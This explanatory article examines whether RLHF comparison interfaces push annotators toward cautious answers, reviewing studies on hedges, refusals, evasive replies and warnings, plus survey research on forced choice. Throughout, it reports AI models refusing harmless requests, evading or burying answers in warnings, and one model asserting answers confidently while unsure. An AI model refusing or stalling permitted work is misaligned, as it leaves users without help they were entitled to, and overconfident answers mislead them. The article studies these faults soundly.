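# Pairwise comparison interfaces and annotators' bias toward cautious answers

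## What does an annotator see, and how does the choice train a model?

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and says which is better. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay annotators directly or through a contractor to read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The companies then use many thousands of these picks to train a model to give better answers.

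Models trained on pairwise comparisons sometimes refuse harmless requests or qualify a plain answer so heavily that it is hard to find. People may like careful answers, or the task's screen, instructions and pay may lead annotators to pick careful answers more often than they would under another design. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires knowing how annotators compare answers and how their choices are used in training.

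### One comparison from start to finish

An annotator might see two answers to a harmless medical question, "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day?" Answer A is direct: "Yes. Most healthy adults can safely take both, even at the same time, as long as they keep to the dose on each packet." Answer B is cautious: "It may be fine for some people to take both, but everyone's health is different. These medicines can have serious side effects. Please consult a doctor or pharmacist before you take any medication." Answer A is correct for most adults, and Answer B gives them little to act on.

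Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published one of the early interfaces for comparing replies, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The annotator reads instructions in a pop-up window, types a message to the model and receives two replies. The annotator chooses the more helpful and honest reply by clicking a button on a scale that runs from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, with the annotator writing a follow-up and comparing two new replies each time. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

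The researchers asked annotators to click near the middle of the scale when the replies were equally good or bad. They also asked for an assistant that is "even more humble" on important or sensitive questions and encourages the user to seek expert advice. An annotator who remembers that line has a reason to pick B regardless of their own opinion of it. Afterwards the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference and treated the rest as a win or loss, so a mild preference for B counted as much as a strong one.

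OpenAI used a different interface to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Annotators saw prompts that mostly came from customers. They first scored each answer alone from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it "gives harmful advice". Then they ranked all the answers to that prompt, between four and nine of them. They could skip unclear prompts.

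Either of two features of that screen could tip a close call on the ibuprofen question toward B, though this is conjecture. The annotator knows nothing about the person who wrote the prompt, who might have kidney disease, and has just answered a question about harmful advice when the ranking begins. The written rules mattered too. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluations, where it named medical advice as a "high stakes" domain. The same person could reasonably rank A first under the training rules and B first under the evaluation rules.

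### From clicks to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps.

1. Annotators wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Annotators ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how much annotators would like that answer.
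3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts with no person watching. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty held it close to the model from step 1.

Bai and colleagues trained a working assistant without the written demonstrations, so comparisons can supply most of the human input that training needs. In both projects, annotators influence step 3 through the reward model. If something about the screen led the reward model to score answers like B too highly, those inflated scores would also be used to train the language model on prompts no annotator saw.

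Annotators are usually asked to compare answers rather than write or score them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Bai and colleagues add that human feedback is most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer. Ranking also saves labour, because an annotator who reads the prompt once can produce six pairs by ranking four answers, or 36 by ranking nine.

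Models can also be trained on absolute ratings, as Google's LaMDA chatbot was at around the time of these two projects. Most developers have since trained on comparisons and kept ratings as a supplement, but Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the pairwise format as "a convention, not a law" and includes thumbs-up buttons and written critiques among the other options. A comparison records only which of two answers the annotator preferred, not whether that answer is good, and both may be wrong.

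### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from clicks to scores, reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 1/1.37. A lead of 2 raises this to 88%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

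Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each comparison, the researchers compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the annotator picks B, the probability assigned to that choice was 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. The loss would have been 0.31 if the annotator had picked A. Training reduces the total loss, which in this example means raising B's score and lowering A's. If 73 of every 100 annotators pick B, the loss is lowest when B scores one point above A.

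The probability that an annotator prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set the average score of the human-written demonstrations to 0.

The formula gives each answer to a prompt one fixed worth for the annotator, regardless of which answer it is compared with, what the buttons look like, or how long the annotator has been working. Choices vary only by chance around that worth. Training one reward model on everyone's choices also requires the worths to be the same for all annotators. Preferences must then be consistent across pairs. If A's worth is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A must beat C 88% of the time.

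Real annotators don't meet these conditions. Lambert notes that preferences change during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the answers are complex, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Lambert lists "the annotator's psychology, culture, and the interface they used" among the things reduced to that number. The interface matters most here, but the formula has no term for it. If the interface moves ten annotators in a hundred from A to B, the reward model can only account for the shift by scoring B higher.

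A good fit to annotators' choices doesn't rule out a bias from the interface. Bai and colleagues checked whether score gaps predicted win rates and found a very close match for reward models trained on helpfulness data, with slight under-confidence when they mixed in data on harmful requests. The check used held-out choices from the same data collection, so a reward model that had learned the interface's bias would pass just as easily.

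### How much human comparison remains in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only way to judge a model's answers during training. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem, a program can mark the answer right or wrong, and developers use that mark as a rule-based reward. Where no such check exists, the two dominant forms of supervision are preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring an answer), according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric for the ibuprofen question might award a point for stating that most adults can take both.

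A language model can also do the annotator's job. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large model to judge every pair, for reasons of cost and reproducibility, but states that it did not aim to replace human judgement fully. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which trained models to write long research reports, still took its main reward from human preferences and used scores from an LLM judge as a side constraint.

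The large developers disclose little about their use of preference data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company still engages workers for "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, along with user feedback and synthetic data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes human-preference data among the data used in the model's later training. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 mentioned material from users, "human trainers" and researchers. The equivalent passage in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in a few sentences and doesn't mention human comparisons, but such a short passage is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

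Frontier models still use human preference data, but Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Lambert also writes that many newer teams skip human data because of the expense; a small contract costs about $500,000. The unknown mix of human and AI preferences limits what any study of annotators can explain. A finding about annotators is directly relevant to models trained on human choices. It may not hold for an LLM judge, which has no incentive to finish a shift or protect its pay, though it may have biases of its own.

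### Four kinds of cautious answer

"Cautious" covers several behaviours, and evidence about one often fails to carry over to another. Here are four replies to the ibuprofen question.

| Kind | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Openly declines | "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice." |
| Evasion | Neither declines nor answers | "Pain can be very unpleasant. Have you tried resting?" |
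| Hedging | Answers in words that lower the stated certainty | "It may be possible for some people to take both." |
| Padding with warnings | Answers, then piles on cautions the question did not need | "Yes, within the packet dose. But both drugs can cause serious harm, so always see a doctor first." |

Answer B both hedges and adds filler, as cautious answers often do in practice. Answer A also contains a qualification ("most healthy adults"), but it is accurate and tells readers whether the advice applies to them. A hedge is excessive only when the evidence supports a firmer statement, just as a refusal is over-refusal only when the request is safe.

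Evasion is the easiest of these to miss, because an evasive reply can look like ordinary conversation. When Bai and colleagues asked their trained model "How do we get rid of homeless people?", it replied that it did not understand and asked for clarification. That reply might well have been left out of a count of refusals. More generally, they warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces "safe" responses that never address what the person needs.

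A model can show one kind of caution more than another. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and also that it stated an answer confidently while unsure in a surprising number of cases, which is too little hedging. OpenAI names refusals of harmless requests and excessive caveats as separate faults. Both companies were measuring models, not annotators, but the distinction applies to annotators too, since someone who dislikes refusals may still reward a paragraph of warnings.

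### Interface bias, preference and error

Suppose annotators pick B over A 60% of the time. That figure alone cannot show why.

An annotator may really prefer B, the answer with the warning. They may think of the one reader in fifty who has a stomach ulcer and decide that the warning is worth everyone else's time. Others may disagree with this preference for caution, but it is an opinion about the answers, and the annotator would still hold it if the interface changed.

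Interface bias is a systematic change in labels caused by the task's design, including its instructions, pay and buttons, when the annotators and answers stay the same. To detect it, researchers can randomly assign annotators to two versions of the task and show both groups the same pair of answers. If annotators choose answer B 60% of the time in one version and 45% in the other, the design accounts for the 15-point difference, give or take sampling error. If they choose B 60% of the time in both, the difference between the versions had no visible effect, although a feature common to both could still be influencing the labels. "Bias" doesn't imply that the annotators made a mistake. If a company instructs them to "prefer humble answers" and they do so, it has shifted the labels, quite possibly as it intended.

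Annotators also make random errors when they misread, tire or click the wrong button. These errors favour neither answer, but they shrink a majority. If 80 of 100 attentive annotators would choose A, and a fifth of the group starts clicking at random, A's share falls to 74 and B's rises from 20 to 26. If B is the cautious answer, these errors make it look more popular than it is, but they cannot on their own turn a minority into a majority.

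Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where choosing at random between two answers would give 50%. Bai and colleagues put agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators at about 63%. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's label for most comparisons, so no one can tell whether a given label is a slip or a considered minority view. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that a review of major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methods sections.

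Better agreement figures would help with random error but not with interface bias. If a screen biases every annotator toward B, they will agree more often and the data will look cleaner. Only an experiment that changes the screen can detect this bias. Ouyang and colleagues asked in 2022 for more study of how instructions and interface designs affect the labels and, through them, the model. In the 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert still calls interface design "more of an art than a science".

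## Do annotators favour cautious answers?

People usually prefer the less cautious answer. They choose hedged text slightly less often than plain text, and they reject refusals by a wide margin. Language models used as judges rate refusals more favourably than people do, and in one large dataset the answers a model preferred contained about 50% more hedges than those it rejected. These results rule out the simple explanation that models are over-cautious because people always like caution. They leave open whether a comparison screen pushes annotators toward caution, because cautious answers can lose on every screen but by a smaller margin on some.

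### Hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges in four datasets of paired answers used to train an open reward model. Two came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The fourth has "synthetic" in its name, so people may not have made all the choices counted in the pooled figures. The researchers distinguished "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", from "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain".

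Weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners (expressions of certainty) were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct pairings, annotators chose weakened text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. Zhou and colleagues, who had expected annotators to prefer certainty, concluded that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty.

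The differences are small. About 95% of the texts on each side contained no weakener, so hedging can have decided only a few of the comparisons. The hedged answers may also have been worse. When the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine models, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. An annotator who marks down "I think it's" may be reacting to the tone, or may have noticed that such answers are wrong more often.

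People also have a practical reason to dislike hedged answers, which often mean more work for the person asking. In another of the paper's experiments, 25 participants saw a question about an obscure capital city and the opening words of a model's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain and strengthened openings nearly 90% of the time, but after a weakener they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

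The reward model had a much stronger preference than the annotators. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only an opening, such as "I think it's", as the reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points means the plain version should beat the weakened one 99.7% of the time. One likely reason the annotators' preference was weaker is that the replies in this test differed only in wording, while real answers also differ in accuracy, length and other ways that can matter more than a hedge.

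Counts like these don't separate the effect of tone from that of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the tone of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five models. In a hidden instruction, they told the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", told them to be authoritative and persuasive, or did not specify a tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate, and excluded refusals from the comparison.

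| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 points |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 points |

The researchers counted the fewest factual errors in the cautious answers, while the crowdworkers counted the most in them. An annotator who judged by tone would have picked the less accurate answer. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers were more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

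The 300 checked answers covered five styles, including two that varied the complexity of the language, or about 60 answers per style. The difference between 12.5% and 20.3% is therefore only a handful of answers. The 22-point gap on assertive answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

Cautious answers also received the lowest overall scores. Across all answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though the researchers could not tell which caused which. The crowdworkers saw two answers at a time but scored each from 1 to 5, so they did not have to choose between them. Both this study and the one by Zhou and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a new count of hedges in current human comparisons would be more useful than either.

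### When a model judges the hedges

The direction reverses in VLFeedback, a dataset in which twelve models wrote answers about images and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) counted the hedges in pairs whose word counts differed by no more than 15%, so that length could explain little of the difference. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected answers 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. For "appears to be" and its variants, the ratio was 1.85.

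Some words on their list may not be hedges. "Suggesting" and "indicating" often add content by introducing an inference from the picture, as in "wet streets, suggesting recent rain". Without those two groups of words, the count is 1,748 against 1,217, still a ratio of 1.44. The share of answers with at least one hedge differs far less, at 60.6% against 55.5%, so most of the difference is in how many hedges those answers contain.

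When Liang and colleagues repeated the count after labelling pairs with their own score, which measures how much of an answer's content the image supports, the ratio fell to 1.02. This suggests that GPT-4V favoured the hedged answers for their wording, not because they described the images better. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the researchers designed the score to exclude patterns of language such as hedging.

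They also tested newer judges by editing 96 answers, for example changing "there is" to "there appears to be", while keeping every claim about the image the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the edited answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. The edits also added a stock opening and a filler sentence, so the hedges may account for only part of the rise.

People and models may really disagree about hedges, but the difference could also come from the tasks they were given. "Appears to be" is natural when describing a blurred object in a photograph but irritating when naming a capital city. A fairer test would have people and models judge the same answers.

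*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes how users of Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, type a prompt and read replies from two anonymous models side by side. They can then choose either reply, declare a tie or mark both as bad. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of replies that users had already compared.

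One group of replies in that data admits a limit and then answers anyway, such as a football line-up forecast that begins by saying nobody can be sure. The group includes both hedges and remarks about what the model can't do. With length held constant, the win rate of these replies was lower than that of ordinary ones by 9 percentage points with users as judges, 6 with GPT-4o and 12 with Llama 3. On text, both model judges chose mildly hedged replies less often, much as users did, so the VLFeedback result may be due largely to the images or to GPT-4V.

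### Votes on refusals

People and models differ more clearly on refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, sorted the Arena replies with a classifier that was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled examples and was about 88% accurate. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite something the model lacks, such as live data.

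Users chose ethical refusals 8% of the time and ordinary answers 36% of the time. When an ethical refusal was paired with an ordinary answer, users chose the refusal only 4% of the time. They chose technical refusals more often, 16% of the time overall and 13% against an ordinary answer. Users apparently object less when a model is unable to help than when it is unwilling.

Annotators also chose refusals more often when there was better reason to refuse. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% if it hadn't. They won 15% of the time when the prompt was about illegal acts. But 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts that the tool had not flagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. The low average therefore reflects a good deal of over-refusal, which developers would want annotators to dislike.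 An increase of one standard deviation in a refusal's length was associated with a 9-point increase in its win rate.

The two model judges were far less severe on ethical refusals, as Pasch found by giving them the same pairs:

| Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 0.46 |

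Models declare fewer ties than people, which inflates the win rates they give to every kind of answer. The last column excludes ties, and the difference is still large. GPT-4o and the users roughly agreed on technical refusals. Pasch suggests that models trained to respect safety rules treat an ethical refusal as good conduct. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it.

Even so, GPT-4o and Llama 3 both rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them. Their labels would still discourage refusing on average, though less strongly than users' labels. Both models are now old, and current judges may behave differently.

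Unlike paid annotators, Arena users vote voluntarily and judge replies to their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they wanted. An annotator reading a stranger's prompt loses nothing when the model declines, yet paid annotators also disliked refusals, at least when the request was reasonable. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error and another to score overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, including factual mistakes.

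Newer studies mostly show similar results. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with made-up ones and least with refusals. Where refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but not enough to compensate for the refusals.

Users' behaviour after a refusal varies more than their votes do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched chat logs for near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then checked whether the user sent another message. This comes close to an experiment because models pick their words partly at random, so chance decides much of who gets refused. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, users were less likely to send another message after a refusal. The drop ranged from about 3 percentage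 points for GPT-4o on one log to 17 for the original GPT-4. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, though in one of them users seemed more likely to continue, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying the request.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen and rejected answers in human preference data and found that refusal did little to tell them apart. This contradicts the Arena finding, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. If annotators prefer refusals on dangerous prompts and dislike them on harmless ones, the two tendencies can cancel out when all the prompts are pooled, and annotators will look indifferent on average. Analysing safe and unsafe prompts separately would show whether that happened. Without that analysis, the finding is a reason not to assume that paid annotators dislike refusals as strongly as Arena users do.

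### Evasive answers

People tolerate evasive answers much better than plain refusals. The main evidence is a user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built QueryShift, a set of 45 harmless-looking questions, each paired with one innocent and one malicious reason for asking. Six annotators checked the reasons for each question, and the researchers kept only questions on which at least five agreed. In the study, 480 participants rated 3,840 replies to 20 of these questions.

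Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots, playing someone with an innocent motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from somebody who wanted material to offend people. After each question the participant read a single reply and rated it on seven-point scales for satisfaction, frustration and other reactions. GPT-4o had written the replies in five styles:

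- A direct refusal declines and stops.
- An explained refusal gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers something related.
- "Partial compliance" talks about the subject in general terms, without either refusing or giving what the person asked for.
- Full compliance answers the question.

"Partial compliance" is a milder term for evasion. The sample reply to the request for jokes contained no jokes, only the observations that humour has long been part of human culture and often relies on wordplay.

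Participants liked full compliance best, whichever motive they were playing, and partial compliance second. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance reduced positive reactions less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what the participant had expected, and motive made almost no difference.

Participants saw one reply at a time, which may have made the evasive replies look better. Nobody read the vague paragraph about humour next to an actual joke, and a reply that withholds everything useful might look much worse beside a full answer. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Their results also differ from at least one earlier set of labels, in which Anthropic's early crowdworkers often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

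The researchers also scored the five styles with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance was often the lowest-scoring way of not answering, and several models scored direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious. On a second set of questions that sounded harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower.

Zheng and colleagues treat this as a conflict between reward models and users. The conflict is worrying when requests are innocent, but less so when they are malicious. Somebody pretending to want offensive material will naturally be pleased to get it, and a developer has good reason to train a model against satisfying that person. A reward model that scores refusals higher in such cases may be working as intended.

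### Answers with warnings attached

A model can sound confident and still respond to a request mostly with warnings. Hosking and colleagues found Llama 2 13B unusually assertive for the quality of its answers. But when they asked it how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it gave no recipe and warned that the drink might be illegal to make at home and might contain toxic ingredients.

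Arena data also cover the milder case, in which the model voices an ethical concern and then does what the user asked. These replies won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Their overall win rate was 38%, slightly higher than that of ordinary answers, but Pasch points out that some of their opponents were refusals, which lose to almost any other reply. With length and other features held constant, voicing a concern was associated with a win rate about 7 points lower, compared with 37 points lower for an ethical refusal.

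Other groups of people seem to judge moral caution differently. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared which traits win in several collections of human choices. Arena voters did little to reward replies that included ethical considerations or avoided harm, but the choices in MultiPref and PRISM favoured them. PRISM concentrates on questions about values, where an ethical remark may be part of a good answer. MultiPref combines votes from experts and non-experts on more ordinary prompts. This is the best evidence in these studies that people sometimes reward caution, but both collections differ from Arena in their judges, prompts and interfaces, so it is unclear which difference matters.

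### Why the interface remains untested

| Kind of caution | Study | Judge | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Zhou and colleagues | Mainly annotators | Slightly against | Hedges in 4.47% of chosen and 5.02% of rejected texts |
| Hedging and cautious tone | Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Against | Lowest quality scores of any style |
| Hedging, on images | Liang and colleagues | GPT-4V | For | 1.48 times as many hedges in preferred answers |
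| Ethical refusal | Pasch | Arena users | Strongly against | 8% wins, 51% losses |
| Ethical refusal | Pasch | GPT-4o | Against | 31% wins, 50% losses |
| Evasion | Zheng and colleagues | Study participants | Against, but better than refusal | Less than half the penalty of a direct refusal |
| Warnings | Pasch | Arena users | Against | 27% wins against ordinary answers |

A test for interface bias must vary the interface while keeping the annotators and answers the same. None of the studies in the table did this. Some changed the answers by rewording them or assigning different styles of refusal. The Arena analysis kept the answers but replaced the human annotators with models, so it measures the effect of changing the judge. A count of hedges in existing data changes none of these things, so its results include any effects of the original interface and instructions.

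Comparing one study with another doesn't show whether the interface affects how annotators judge caution. Arena users, who could declare a tie, were much harder on caution than a reader might expect from Zheng's study, in which participants rated single replies. The difference could come from the interface, but it could equally come from the prompts, the wording of the refusals, or the fact that Arena users wanted an answer while Zheng's participants were acting out a role.

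Annotators' general dislike of caution doesn't show that the interface is unbiased. Suppose the same annotators compare the same answers on two interfaces, and refusals win 8% of the time on the first and 4% on the second. The first is biased toward refusals relative to the second, even though refusals lose heavily on both. A reward model trained on labels from the first would penalise refusing less than it should. An interface might also bias annotators against caution, leading them to reject useful hedges because a quick comparison favours whichever answer sounds surer.

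One result shows that the form annotators fill in can change their judgements. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of answers, and another group score the same answers after going through a checklist of errors. For almost every type of error, the second group's scores followed the errors more closely. The checklist apparently drew attention to faults that people would otherwise have weighed less. Different people did the two tasks, and the researchers did not report whether the checklist raised or lowered the scores of cautious answers. Still, the result lends some support to the conjecture that InstructGPT's question about harmful advice affected the rankings that followed it.

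## What does forcing a choice do when neither answer is clearly better?

Many comparison screens force the annotator to pick a winner, with no option to answer "equal", "neither" or "unsure". This does no harm when one answer is clearly better. But when the annotator has no preference, the screen records one anyway, and the reward model's training data doesn't distinguish it from a real preference.

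How forcing a choice affects cautious answers depends on how people choose when they have no basis for preferring either answer. Random picks would move win rates toward 50%, while a shared rule of thumb, such as choosing the more careful answer when in doubt, would shift everyone's picks in the same direction. Political scientists and consumer researchers have studied both possibilities for decades. Several of their experiments changed the response options while keeping the questions or products the same, which the studies of hedges and refusals did not do.

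### Answers from people with no opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined how the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's answer in one interview poorly predicted their answer in the next. Converse argued that many of these people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers now call such an answer a non-attitude.

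Converse's model divided the public into people with a fixed opinion and people who answer at random. Suppose 60 people in 100 have an opinion on a yes-or-no question and 40 don't. If all 100 are interviewed twice, about 20 of the 40 will change their answer and the other 20 will repeat it by chance. About 80 people will then look consistent, although a quarter of them have no opinion.

The third interview makes the model testable. If only people who answer at random change sides, then everyone who switched between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second and third answers should be unrelated. On a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the model predicted the actual correlations almost perfectly. On the other questions its predictions were close, and a small number of people who had really changed their minds could account for the difference.

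*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same three rounds of interviews and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Its main objection was that an answer can vary over time even when the attitude behind it is real. Someone mildly in favour of a policy might say yes twice and no once. Similarly, an annotator who changes a label on a second reading may just as easily have a weak preference as none.

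The psychologist Jon Krosnick explained careless answers differently. In his theory of satisficing, people often have an opinion, or could form one, but give the first acceptable response to save effort. If Converse is right, adding a "don't know" option to a survey lets people without an opinion say so, but if Krosnick is right, it also lets people with an opinion skip the work of finding it. Krosnick and colleagues examined face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and concluded in 2002 that the option reduced the number of people who gave an opinion without improving the answers that remained. Many survey organisations follow their advice not to offer it.

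### What a "don't know" button changes

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked 4,810 American adults from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw a "don't know" button.

People with the button declined to give an opinion 15% of the time. The rate ranged from about 6% on the easiest question to 38.5% on the federal estate tax. Both groups could skip any question, but people without the button skipped only 10 times in 19,240. One participant saw the estate tax question first with the button and later without it, and wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

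Letting survey respondents skip therefore did almost nothing to identify those without an opinion. OpenAI's annotators could skip unclear prompts, but if they behaved like these respondents, few would have skipped just because two answers seemed equally good.

If people without an opinion guess when they have to answer, removing the button should move the overall result toward 50–50. Across the eight questions, the result moved toward 50–50 by an average of one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Only the question on COVID vaccines showed a statistically clear shift on its own, and that shift was 3 points.

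The least informed respondents, the 18% of the sample who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics, shifted their answers much more on some issues. With the button available, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax, and without it the group split almost evenly. Their answers on abortion shifted by about 7 points and on an infrastructure bill by nearly 6, both toward an even split. The best informed respondents hardly moved on any of these issues.

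On three questions, the least informed respondents' answers did not move toward 50–50 without the opt-out button. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that these respondents may have relied on the most prominent consideration instead of guessing. This is more troubling for annotation than random guessing, which weakens a majority, because a consideration that occurs to everyone can create a majority.

The experiment partly supports Krosnick. About one in ten of the well-informed respondents also pressed the button, and the balance of opinion among the rest stayed the same, so some who pressed it may have been saving effort. But people who had the button and answered anyway felt surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax, as one would expect if the least sure had pressed the button instead. Other research that Elkjær and Wlezien review also finds that people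 who say "don't know" mostly lack the knowledge to answer.

One exception in that research could matter for caution. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that some people say "don't know" to hide an opinion they expect others to disapprove of, for example on racial integration. An annotator who prefers a blunt answer to a sensitive question might likewise report that the two answers are equal. The blunt answer would lose a vote while the cautious one kept all of its votes, so letting annotators declare a tie can add a bias as well as remove one.

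Paid members of an online panel choosing between two options resemble annotators in some ways, but a person asked about the estate tax has to search their memory, whereas an annotator can compare two answers on the screen. This should often produce a real preference. However, an annotator with no medical training who must choose between two replies about ibuprofen can see that one is more cautious but may not know whether the caution is necessary. That annotator is closer to the respondents who knew little about politics.

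### Shoppers who can leave the shop

Consumer researchers have studied a similar problem by letting people buy nothing. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), Ravi Dhar asked 190 students to imagine shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. Some students saw a single attractive product. Others saw it alongside a second product that was either about equally attractive or clearly worse. All could put off the decision, either to gather more information or to look for something else.

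When Dhar added a second, equally attractive product, the share of students who put off the decision rose by 12 percentage points. If people simply bought whenever something was good enough, the addition shouldn't have made them more likely to wait, because the first product was still available. Students hesitated because the products were so close overall, and whether the products differed on two features or four made no significant difference.

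In a later experiment in the same series, Dhar let people practise putting a money value on the differences between products before they chose. How closely matched the products were then had much less effect on whether people put off the decision. This suggests that people had hesitated because their preferences were unsettled, and that a little practice helped settle them.

Dhar distinguishes indifference from indecision. An indifferent person doesn't care which option they get and may as well choose at random, while an undecided person cares but isn't ready to commit. Both would press a "no preference" button if they had one, but in a forced choice both must pick an option. The undecided person is probably easier to influence, because they are still looking for a reason to choose one option.

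Dhar and Itamar Simonson studied which option undecided people take when they have to choose. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), they compared people's choices among products with and without an option to buy nothing. They found that this option drew disproportionately from safe, middling products, which means that forcing a choice favours such products.

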